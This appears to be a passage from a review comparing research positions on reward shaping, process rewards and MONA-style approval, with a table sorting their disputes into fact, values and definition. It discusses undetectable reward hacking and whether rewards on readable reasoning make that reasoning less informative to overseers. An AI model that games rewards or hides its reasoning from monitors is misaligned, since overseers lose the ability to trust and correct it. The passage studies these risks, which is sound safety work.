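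Process rewards conflict with this position if they score the model's private reasoning, but not if they score its actions, such as running a test, or the solution steps it submits as its answer.

### What the positions agree on and dispute

None of the five positions supports adding a bonus that looks helpful, tuning it until the system behaves, and never measuring its effect on the task. None relies on the idea that a rising training reward proves a system is getting better. All of them allow designers to supply know-how through the starting policy. Two of MONA's three experiments began with a pretrained model, and Stuhlmüller and Byun would train each step partly on human demonstrations.

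Their disagreements are of different kinds, and experiments can settle only some of them.

| Question | Kind of dispute | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How often must a system succeed before a reward for results is enough? | Fact | Training with and without shaping from several starting success rates |
| Do habits outlast an annealed term? | Fact | Long runs with the same final reward, with and without the term |
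| Can approval that ignores results train a competent agent on long tasks? | Fact | Full-length training with learned approval on realistic work |
| Do rewards for readable language make reasoning less informative? | Fact | Tasks where researchers know what caused the answer, with and without the reward |
| How much performance is worth giving up to prevent cheating that nobody can detect? | Values | Experiments can show the price, but not whether to pay it |
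| Does an exploration bonus or a step count break the rule against shaping? | Definition | Agreement on which usage of "shaping" applies |
| Is shaping safe only if the best policy stays the same? | Definition | A statement of what the shaping is for |

Knox and colleagues disagree with Farquhar and colleagues less than it seems, because "safe" has different meanings here. Shaping is usually called safe if it leaves the best policies unchanged. MONA's approval is unsafe by that standard, since by design it changes which behaviour training favours. But Knox and colleagues want the best policies to stay the same under a true reward that the designer has stated correctly. Farquhar and colleagues study tasks where nobody can state the true reward correctly, and where the best policy under the stated reward may cheat.
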